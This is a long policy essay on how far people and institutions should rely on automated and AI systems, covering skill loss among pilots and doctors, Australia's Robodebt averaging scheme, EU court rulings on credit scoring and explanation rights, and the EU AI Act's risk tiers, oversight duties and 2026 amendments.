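The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already issued a safety alert in January 2013 that urged airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions were suitable. That alert was only advice, but a binding US rule now requires airline pilots to train in a simulator for some of the situations that had led to crashes, including flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings and recovering from a stall. Regulators have found it harder to know whether pilots stay competent between sessions. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for lacking a good way to assess this.

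Nobody has measured how many accidents the guidance has prevented, because serious crashes are too rare and too much else about flying has changed. There is better evidence that skills fade without practice. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń's team cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, in which long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots.

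Pilots' thinking skills may fade faster than their manual flying skills. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which cognitive skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures, suffered most. If so, steering by hand on a clear day exercises the skills that last best, and pilots also need to practise working out where they are and what to do next without the computer's help. Doctors and loan officers, whose work is mostly judgement, probably need to practise making decisions unaided too.

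### Four ways to keep a skill alive

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off" periods, in which doctors work or train with the software disabled. With real patients, these periods can cause more missed adenomas than they prevent. Suppose a clinic does 2,000 colonoscopies a year and its software is out of action for 2% of them. If unaided detection has fallen by six percentage points, the clinic misses adenomas in two or three extra patients a year. To prevent this, it might switch the software off for every tenth examination. If the software normally raises detection by four points, the clinic would then miss adenomas in about eight extra patients a year.

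Simulators avoid this drawback, which is one reason airlines use them. Outages are a weaker reason for doctors to practice than the fact that they need their own skill at spotting growths every working day. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that AI helps less reliably with some flat growths, known as serrated lesions. AI also cannot mark growths in a stretch of bowel that the doctor never pointed the camera at.

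**Tests without AI.** Hospitals could record doctors' performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues propose. A licensing body could likewise make part of an exam AI-free. Trattner adds that a fair test of what people retain should use new cases and come some time after they last practised with the tool. Schools need such tests most, because teachers can no longer learn much from homework marks. In the Chinese study, among students with AI who scored above average on homework, higher homework scores tended to go with lower exam scores.

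Testing should come before compulsory practice in most professions, because it costs less and would show whether there is a loss to prevent. A regulator that had required monthly unaided sessions for every endoscopist based on the Polish study might have wasted a great deal of their time.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles, most of whom could buy clues from an AI. People improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. How often they asked made no difference once the researchers accounted for this. This is a correlation from a single session of about an hour, but it supports having users commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In colonoscopy, the software could hide its marks while the doctor inspects a section of bowel, then show them before the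 camera moves on. The doctor would get practice and the patient would still get a second look, though someone would have to test whether the delay itself causes misses.

A rule that users must try a task first would be harder to impose on general-purpose chatbots. An adult who wants a quick translation doesn't want to attempt it first, and a student who finds the school's tutoring app too demanding can open another app. The rule suits products that schools and employers choose for people who are meant to be learning.

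Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. In a school, this might mean supervised hours in which students write and calculate without AI. In a profession, it might mean a first year of training in which juniors draft and diagnose for themselves. Sanctuaries do not depend on how any particular product works, so students could not escape them by switching apps. But they take up time, and few employers will pay for a slow first year unless their rivals must too, so a professional body might have to require it of all of them.

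AI companies are unlikely to do much to preserve people's skills unprompted. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on deskilling. They argue that companies have no financial reason to encourage people to use their products less, and call for regulation and public information campaigns. For high-stakes work, a duty to maintain skills would best fall on the deployer, such as a hospital or airline, rather than the software company, because the deployer controls the rota and the training budget.

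### Which skills can go

Losing a skill usually does no harm. Few people can shoe a horse or do long division quickly, and nobody proposes compulsory practice. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation," because a doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps can spend more on deciding what to do about them. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is unavailable, works badly or misleads them.

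That condition can be turned into a rough test. Let *n* be the number of times a year that a person must act without the tool or overrule it, *d* the amount by which having the skill lowers the chance of disaster each time, *L* the loss if disaster strikes and *m* the yearly cost of staying in practice. The skill is worth keeping when

*n × d × L > m*

Suppose an airline captain meets an emergency that calls for manual flying once in 10,000 years of work, that practice cuts the chance of a crash in that emergency by 20 percentage points, and that a crash costs £500 million. Practice is then worth £10,000 a year per captain, which would pay for some simulator time. By the same reasoning, remembering telephone numbers isn't worth practising, because losing a phone is only a nuisance and a friend can usually look the number up.

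Whether a skill is worth keeping can depend on who has it. A weekend sailor with a spare satellite receiver can do without navigation by the stars. But a navy has to expect an enemy to jam the signal, and the US Naval Academy, which dropped the subject in the late 1990s, began teaching it again in 2015. It also matters how quickly someone needs the skill. The crew of Flight 447 had about four minutes to regain control after the autopilot disconnected. But if a bank's credit model fails, the bank can stop lending for a week and call in the few people who still know how to assess loans by hand, so it doesn't need to train everyone.

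The formula leaves out how much a skill helps people learn other skills. A 13-year-old will rarely need to add fractions without a calculator, so on the formula alone they could stop practising. But algebra builds on fractions, and a pupil who skips them will struggle with it even with a calculator. Schools therefore have reason to protect some skills that no adult would need in an emergency.

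## Robodebt and the SCHUFA credit score: when relying on a result means letting it decide

Skilled staff can catch a machine's mistakes only if their employer still has them check its results. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients based on a computer calculation, often without any official checking whether the person really owed it. The scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, used a simple division rather than modern AI, and it gave wrong answers for people whose earnings went up and down. Robodebt matters here because a government could rely on a much more capable system in the same way.

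### How averaging produced false debts

Australia pays working-age benefits by the fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings for each fortnight, and the benefit shrank as their earnings rose. The tax office had records of how much each person had earned over the year, but often not of when they had earned it. Robodebt compared the two sets of records. If they didn't match and the recipient didn't supply fortnightly figures, the software divided the annual income by the number of fortnights and recalculated the benefit as though the person had earned that amount in each one.

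Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefit from January to June. They truthfully report no earnings while on benefit and owe nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, which assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 on benefit. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, so someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$100. Averaging therefore makes it appear that the government overpaid by A$450 a fortnight and that the person owes A$5,850.

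Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same all year. But people claim benefits when they are out of work or short of hours, so their average for the year usually overstates what they earned while claiming. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, according to an article in The Conversation whose author also wrote an expert report on averaging. A student who worked full time over the summer could appear to have had a steady job during term.

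The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was inaccurate and contrary to the law on calculating income. The law based the benefit on what a person had actually earned in the fortnight. An annual average could be a reason to investigate a case, but it couldn't prove a debt.

### Who had to do the checking

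Before Robodebt, officials used the same tax data as a lead. When the records disagreed, an officer investigated and could require the employer to hand over payroll records. The department handled about 20,000 of these cases a year. By late 2016, without these investigations, it was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

The letters told people to go online and confirm or correct their income. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some had to find payslips that were more than five years old. Anyone who couldn't find them, or who had moved house and never saw the letter, could end up with a debt calculated from the average. Recipients therefore had to show that they didn't owe the money, although normally whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists.

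This saved the department money, but it moved the work of checking onto the people who would suffer from an error, and made that work harder. An officer could compel an employer to produce its records, while a former waiter whose café had closed could not.

Deanna Amato received a demand for about A$2,750 and challenged the debt in the Federal Court. When the department recalculated it from her actual fortnightly pay, it came to A$1.48.

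Over four and a half years the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or about A$2,000 each.

### Why warnings did not stop it

Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, said in 2023 that in 2016 he had warned ministers and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that the scheme was unlawful, and the department never had it finalised.

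Successful individual appeals did not change how the department calculated debts. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled that an averaged income could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, a step that would have risked a binding ruling against it, and kept averaging other people's incomes. Because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, other claimants had no easy way to learn that someone had already won on the same point.

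Outside watchdogs did poorly too. The Ombudsman's 2017 report criticised how the department treated people but did not challenge the legality of averaging. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the Royal Commission's final report criticised both the Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner. Averaging stopped only in November 2019, shortly before the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid.

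Officials could work out Robodebt's flaw on paper, and several did, so it is a bad example of a machine too complicated for anyone to understand. But the scheme was a budget measure, and the government had already counted the savings. Stopping the scheme meant admitting that the government had to give the money back.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese repeated those words when he accepted the report (*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Some recipients went without food, and some took their own lives. The commission's 57 recommendations included plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear route to review, and access for independent experts to the rules the software applies.

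The government settled a first class action in November 2020. It agreed to repay A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation, and dropped the debts that people had not yet paid. The Royal Commission then revealed how much officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement as too low. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, to be shared by about 125,000 people, or about A$3,800 each on average. The Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, most of which appears to be the unlawful debts themselves.

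### When a credit score is the decision

Nobody doubted who had decided to send the Robodebt letters. But lending can involve two companies, and each can say it didn't make the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the loan decisions.

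The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA.

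The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). The judges considered three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and its effect had to be significant. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly enough to include "a measure" that affects someone, and the judges held that a calculated score could qualify. SCHUFA's scoring was solely automated. The effect was significant because, as a German court in Wiesbaden had found, a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore treated a score with that much influence on the outcome as a decision itself.

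Producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person scored.

The judges also explained that if SCHUFA did not count as having made a decision, OQ could not demand the logic of the score from it. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling closes this gap by placing the duty to explain the score on SCHUFA, which has the information.

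The CJEU held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. A company may take the automated decisions it covers only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result, and a law that authorises such decisions must provide the same safeguards. The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

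The same reasoning applies however the score is made. A company that sold AI-generated ratings of job applicants would be in SCHUFA's position if employers rejected nearly everyone with a low rating. The provider of an AI system can therefore become a decision-maker if deployers rely heavily enough on the system.

That is also the ruling's main weakness. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with a low score, while another also looks at their income and savings and refuses 60%. The first bank clearly "draws strongly" on the score. It is harder to say whether the second does, and the judges gave no threshold. Both banks may buy the same score from an agency that doesn't know how either uses it. A regulator could settle many of these cases if lenders had to record how often they depart from the score, and the agency could use the same figure to determine whether Article 22 applies to it.

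### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but doesn't specify what a company must tell them. An Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract did much to clarify this.

A mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford the contract. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit. This could hardly be the full explanation, since the operator had refused her for bad credit. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained itself adequately. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK sued again.

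An expert appointed by the second court proposed that the agency give CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The agency would also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check all this.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU took a different approach, holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and why it produced their result. However complex the system is, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't concise and intelligible enough. In this case the agency also had to explain why the score it had sent CK differed from the one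 that led to the refusal.

For a credit profile, the judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might say that the operator would have accepted the customer if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one. She can then check whether the agency has her address history right, and she knows what would help next time.

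This kind of explanation suits modern AI better than a demand for the formula. A company can change one fact about an applicant, run the system again and see whether the answer changes, even though nobody can read a reason for refusing a loan off the billions of numbers inside a large neural network. A chatbot's own account of why it rejected someone would be much weaker evidence of the principles "actually applied", which the CJEU asked for.

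A customer can learn from such an explanation that a longer stay at her address would have helped, without learning whether address history predicts unpaid bills or works against recent immigrants. She doesn't have the data on thousands of customers needed to answer those questions, but a regulator can demand it.

Companies may still protect trade secrets, but the CJEU required a company that claims secrecy to give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

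### Has the EU weakened these rights?

The EU has not changed Article 22 of the GDPR so far, but it may do so soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would replace people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that companies may make such decisions only on the three existing grounds. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed signs that the member states would drop the restructuring (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026).

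A later draft of the member states' position, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right. But it kept another of the Commission's ideas that probably matters more, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A rejected borrower can now argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to leave the decision to software. The change would remove that argument, though the borrower would still have the right to have a person intervene afterwards.

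The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. That could affect requests for explanations, because the right to an explanation is part of the right of access. Someone who asks how a score works usually wants a loan or a job, and a company might argue that this is a purpose other than data protection. The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft narrowed the proposal to requests where the company can demonstrate abusive intent.

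Member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). By then, members of the Parliament had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to noyb's *Ranking*. For now, Article 22 and the right to an explanation apply as the CJEU interpreted them.

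The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most solely automated decisions as long as people receive information about them and can obtain human intervention and contest the result. This makes it more important that those safeguards work.

### Do people use their rights, and do they win?

Notifying people about automated decisions is the easiest safeguard to provide, but it is also very easily made useless. A 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they leave to computers, but few people read those policies. Robodebt recipients did get a letter about their own case, but it did not explain plainly how the department would calculate the debt. Adding a sentence such as "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000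 in every fortnight of the year" would have shown many of them the mistake at once.

Explanations therefore work best when the person knows a fact that the organisation has got wrong. They also help when people pool what they learn. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court ruled for several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers had the support of a union and lawyers, which a rejected borrower rarely has.

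Human review before the decision has a mixed record. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in only 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, listed reasons including lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective, though the low rate could also mean that the formula was good. That belief is close to automation bias, which also appeared in the Wharton experiments. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people generally can't do what such policies expect of them.

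A study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, which included information the score left out. A reviewer who sees only the score can't make that comparison.

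Appeals come after the decision and depend on somebody bringing them. There is little data on how often people contest automated decisions under Article 22, but US health insurance gives some indication. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public scheme for older Americans, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. KFF, a health research organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they reconsidered. Not all the refusals were automated, and some reversals came from better paperwork.

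Out of every 100 refusals, people appealed about 12 and won about 10. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate was probably much lower among the 88 that nobody appealed. But even if only one in five of those was wrong, about 18 wrong refusals would have stood, nearly twice as many as the appeals corrected. Appeals are worth having for those who use them, but they are a poor way to find out how often a system errs.

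A random audit does that better and doesn't need anyone to complain. Suppose an agency plans to send 100,000 automated demands. It could have staff investigate 400 of them in full, which would cost A$20,000 at A$50 each. If a fifth of the demands were wrong, the audit would find about 80 mistakes, and the agency would know the true error rate to within about four percentage points before it sent the rest.

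None of this requires a person to review every decision, and doing so would waste much of the benefit of automation. Errors in a person's favour usually harm them less than errors against them, so an agency could let software close cases where nobody seems to owe anything and have officials check those that would end in a demand for payment. Banks could similarly automate many approvals and give staff more say over refusals, though borrowers are also harmed by loans they can't repay.

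If a tribunal finds a fault in an agency's method, the agency should also have to either appeal the ruling or stop using the method and recheck everyone it has already applied it to. Under this rule, Carney's decision in March 2017 would have forced the Australian government to defend averaging in a higher court or give it up more than two years before it did.

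## The EU AI Act: sorting uses of AI by what is at stake

Privacy law mostly helps people after a computer has made a decision about them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies earlier by placing duties on the companies and public bodies that sell or use AI systems. It tries to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes reliance in law by imposing heavy duties for uses that could do serious harm and light or no duties for the rest.

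### How the Act assigns a system to a tier

The Act covers only AI, which it defines as software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count. Robodebt's division would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though a false debt is just as harmful when a simple formula produces it. An AI system that did the same job would be high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes reclaiming public benefits. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think SCHUFA's credit score probably falls outside the Act too.

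If the software is AI, the provider checks it against the bans in Article 5. The banned uses include social scoring, inferring employees' emotions at work and some forms of manipulation. A ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026.

A use of AI that is not banned can still be high-risk in one of two ways. The first is through EU product safety law, which already covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. AI that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), software that tunes a gas appliance is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak, but a thermostat that learns a household's routine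 is not if a failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills. These guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

The second way is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes marking exams, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The Commission can add more uses in these areas. Advising a saver to move a £50,000 pension is not on the list, although bad advice could cost the saver years of income.

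Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
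- prepare material for someone else's assessment.

The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate people automatically, for instance by predicting how well they will do a job. Providers decide whether their system qualifies, without needing an authority's approval beforehand. They must register the system in an EU database and write down their reasoning, which authorities can ask to see.

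Article 50 requires providers and deployers of some systems, whether or not they are high-risk, to disclose that AI is involved. The Act imposes almost no duties on providers and deployers of other systems, such as spam filters.

The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. Because this estimate counts each system once, even a chatbot with a billion users, it is a poor measure of how much people rely on these systems.

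### A hiring filter, a film recommender and a chatbot

Suppose a retailer receives 1,000 job applications and buys software that scores them and shows a recruiter the best 50. Annex III lists software that filters job applications, and the filter is still high-risk even though the recruiter makes the final choice. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* explains that the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid that classification. The filter does more than preparatory work, because it eliminates 950 people before the recruiter reads any applications. Scoring applicants is also profiling, which rules out the exemption for preparatory work anyway. A program that only put every CV into the same layout would probably be exempt.

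The provider must manage the filter's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records, state its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The retailer must tell applicants that it is using AI to help choose among them, and must assign competent staff to oversee the filter.

The Act imposes almost no requirements on a film recommender. It isn't on the list of high-risk uses, no product-safety law requires an outside assessment of it, and a bad suggestion does little harm. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to classify the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, because they affect what millions of people see, but the final Act left them out.

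Suppose someone with chest pain asks a general-purpose chatbot whether they might be having a heart attack. Annex III covers some uses in healthcare, such as triage of emergency patients, but not medical advice in general, so the chatbot could be high-risk only through the product route. An app sold for diagnosing chest pain is a medical device and usually needs an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk. But a chatbot provider can say that its product is not for diagnosis. The provider then normally has only the disclosure duties of Article 50, even if the chatbot gives the same answer as the app.

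This is possible because the tiers follow the *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's draft guidelines would limit how far providers can exploit this definition. A system presented as suitable for almost anything would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

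A chatbot could therefore become high-risk because its provider never ruled out using it to sort job applications. The draft might not do as much about diagnosis. A system is high-risk as a medical device only if medical-device law covers it, and the AI Act doesn't extend that law to new products. The draft also concentrates on what providers say about their products, so a provider could perhaps satisfy it by stating everywhere that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, even if the chatbot still answered questions about chest pain.

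### When the stakes depend on the user

The Act gives the person with chest pain little more protection than it gives the film viewer, though that person may have more to lose than any of the job applicants. The provider has disclaimed the use, and the user has no duties either, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

The gap is smaller at work, where the employer may be responsible. An employer who uses a chatbot that is not high-risk to rank CVs may have changed the system's intended purpose. Article 25 can then make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, though few small businesses are likely to know this.

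It makes sense to start from the intended purpose because a company needs to know which rules apply before it sells a product, and it can't foresee everything customers will do with it. A law that treated every chatbot as a medical device because people ask about their health would probably lead providers to block medical questions. That would hurt people who can't afford a doctor and have no other source of advice.

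Most manufacturers can't tell how a customer is about to use their product, but a chatbot receives the user's question before it does anything, so it can usually recognise one about chest pain. Lawmakers could therefore attach some duties to the subject of a question. They might list a dozen high-stakes subjects that people are known to ask about, such as urgent symptoms, medicine doses and debt. Providers of widely used chatbots would have to test the chatbots' accuracy on these subjects and publish the results, whatever their terms of service say. This would cost far less than full high-risk compliance, and nobody would have to read users' conversations. It would not help with harmless-looking questions that turn out to matter, such as a request to translate a label that happens to be on a bottle of pills.

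### Human oversight and automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces on camera, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. (Two people who both trust the machine may of course make the same mistake.)

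Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in its drafting history that explains why it names only this one. They question whether awareness is enough to counter the bias, and warn that providers may read the duty as an instruction to add a warning notice.

Older evidence suggests that a notice won't do much. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, which affected experts as well as novices. In the Wharton experiments, even participants who received payment and feedback accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers. Holding people responsible may work better. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall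 performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Responsibility of this kind is a matter for the employer, but the duty concerning automation bias falls on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier regard this mismatch as a central weakness of Article 14. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and whether anyone gets into trouble for a bad decision. If the retailer's recruiter has four hours for the 950 applications that the filter rejected, each gets about 15 seconds, and no wording on the screen will make that a serious review. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read this as including protection against automation bias. That seems right, though Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

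Laux and Ruschemeier also point out a problem with the exemption in Article 6(3), which rests partly on the idea that a tool has little influence on a decision if it only supports the person making it. Automation bias is the reason to doubt that idea, but Article 14, which contains the duty concerning automation bias, doesn't apply to exempt systems. A provider can therefore avoid that duty by assuming that its users aren't prone to the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that providers who claim the exemption should first have to check their system against Article 14's safeguards.

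Enforcement would be hard even where Article 14 applies. A single bad decision doesn't show that the overseer was biased, and people may disagree about which decisions were bad. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in which a provider treats its applicant filter as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the filter picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the filter fails the provider's test, though one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold and depends more on context, so it is unclear whether an overseer who accepted the result made a mistake.

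More pressure to distrust an AI system can also lead to worse decisions. If a hiring filter is right 95% of the time about whom to reject, a recruiter who keeps overruling it will usually be making a mistake.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They describe testing every oversight arrangement for bias as a possible gold standard, but expect lawmakers to find it too expensive. For many systems, testing need not be expensive. The retailer could slip 20 excellent invented applications into the rejected pile, as airports test screeners with fake weapons, and count how many the recruiter picks out. At 15 seconds each, they would take five minutes to review. If the recruiter picked out only two, the retailer would know that its oversight was not working, and so would a regulator who asked for the figures.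 The test measures whether people catch errors, which is the purpose of Article 14, so nobody has to prove what anyone was aware of.

### Telling people about AI, and teaching them about it

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to label such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission has published guidelines on these duties, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

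These rules help most against deception. A customer who thinks they are chatting with a bank employee can find out that they aren't, and a newspaper can check whether a photograph came from an image generator. The rules do little for the much larger number of people who knowingly ask a chatbot for advice.

Article 4 deals with *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Since February 2025 it has applied to providers and deployers of AI systems in every tier, but it covers only their staff and others who operate AI for them. A hospital, for example, has to consider what its nurses know about AI, though nobody has a similar duty to its patients, who may be asking chatbots about their illnesses at home.

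### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers separated it from the rest of the Digital Omnibus package, including the proposed changes to the GDPR, so that it could take effect before the high-risk duties did (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before those duties were originally due to apply.

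| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring filters | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
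| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Already in force, but weaker |

The change to Article 50 was small. Providers of older systems got four more months to start marking the systems' output. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the date for the other disclosure duties did not change.

Article 4 changed more. Previously, organisations had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union explained that the old duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on small firms. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus does not need a training programme, but the new wording is equally lenient for a bank that uses AI to assess loans,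 at least until the high-risk duties begin. The Commission had originally wanted to leave companies with no binding AI literacy duty.

The case for postponing the high-risk duties is practical. Providers were relying on technical standards to tell them how to comply, but the standards were late. Many countries had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were due in February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* notes that the draft came in the same week as the new deadlines. Without the delay, a small company that sells exam-marking software might have paid for one set of changes in 2026 and another when the standards arrived. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily, so keeping the original deadline might have protected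 them from competition.

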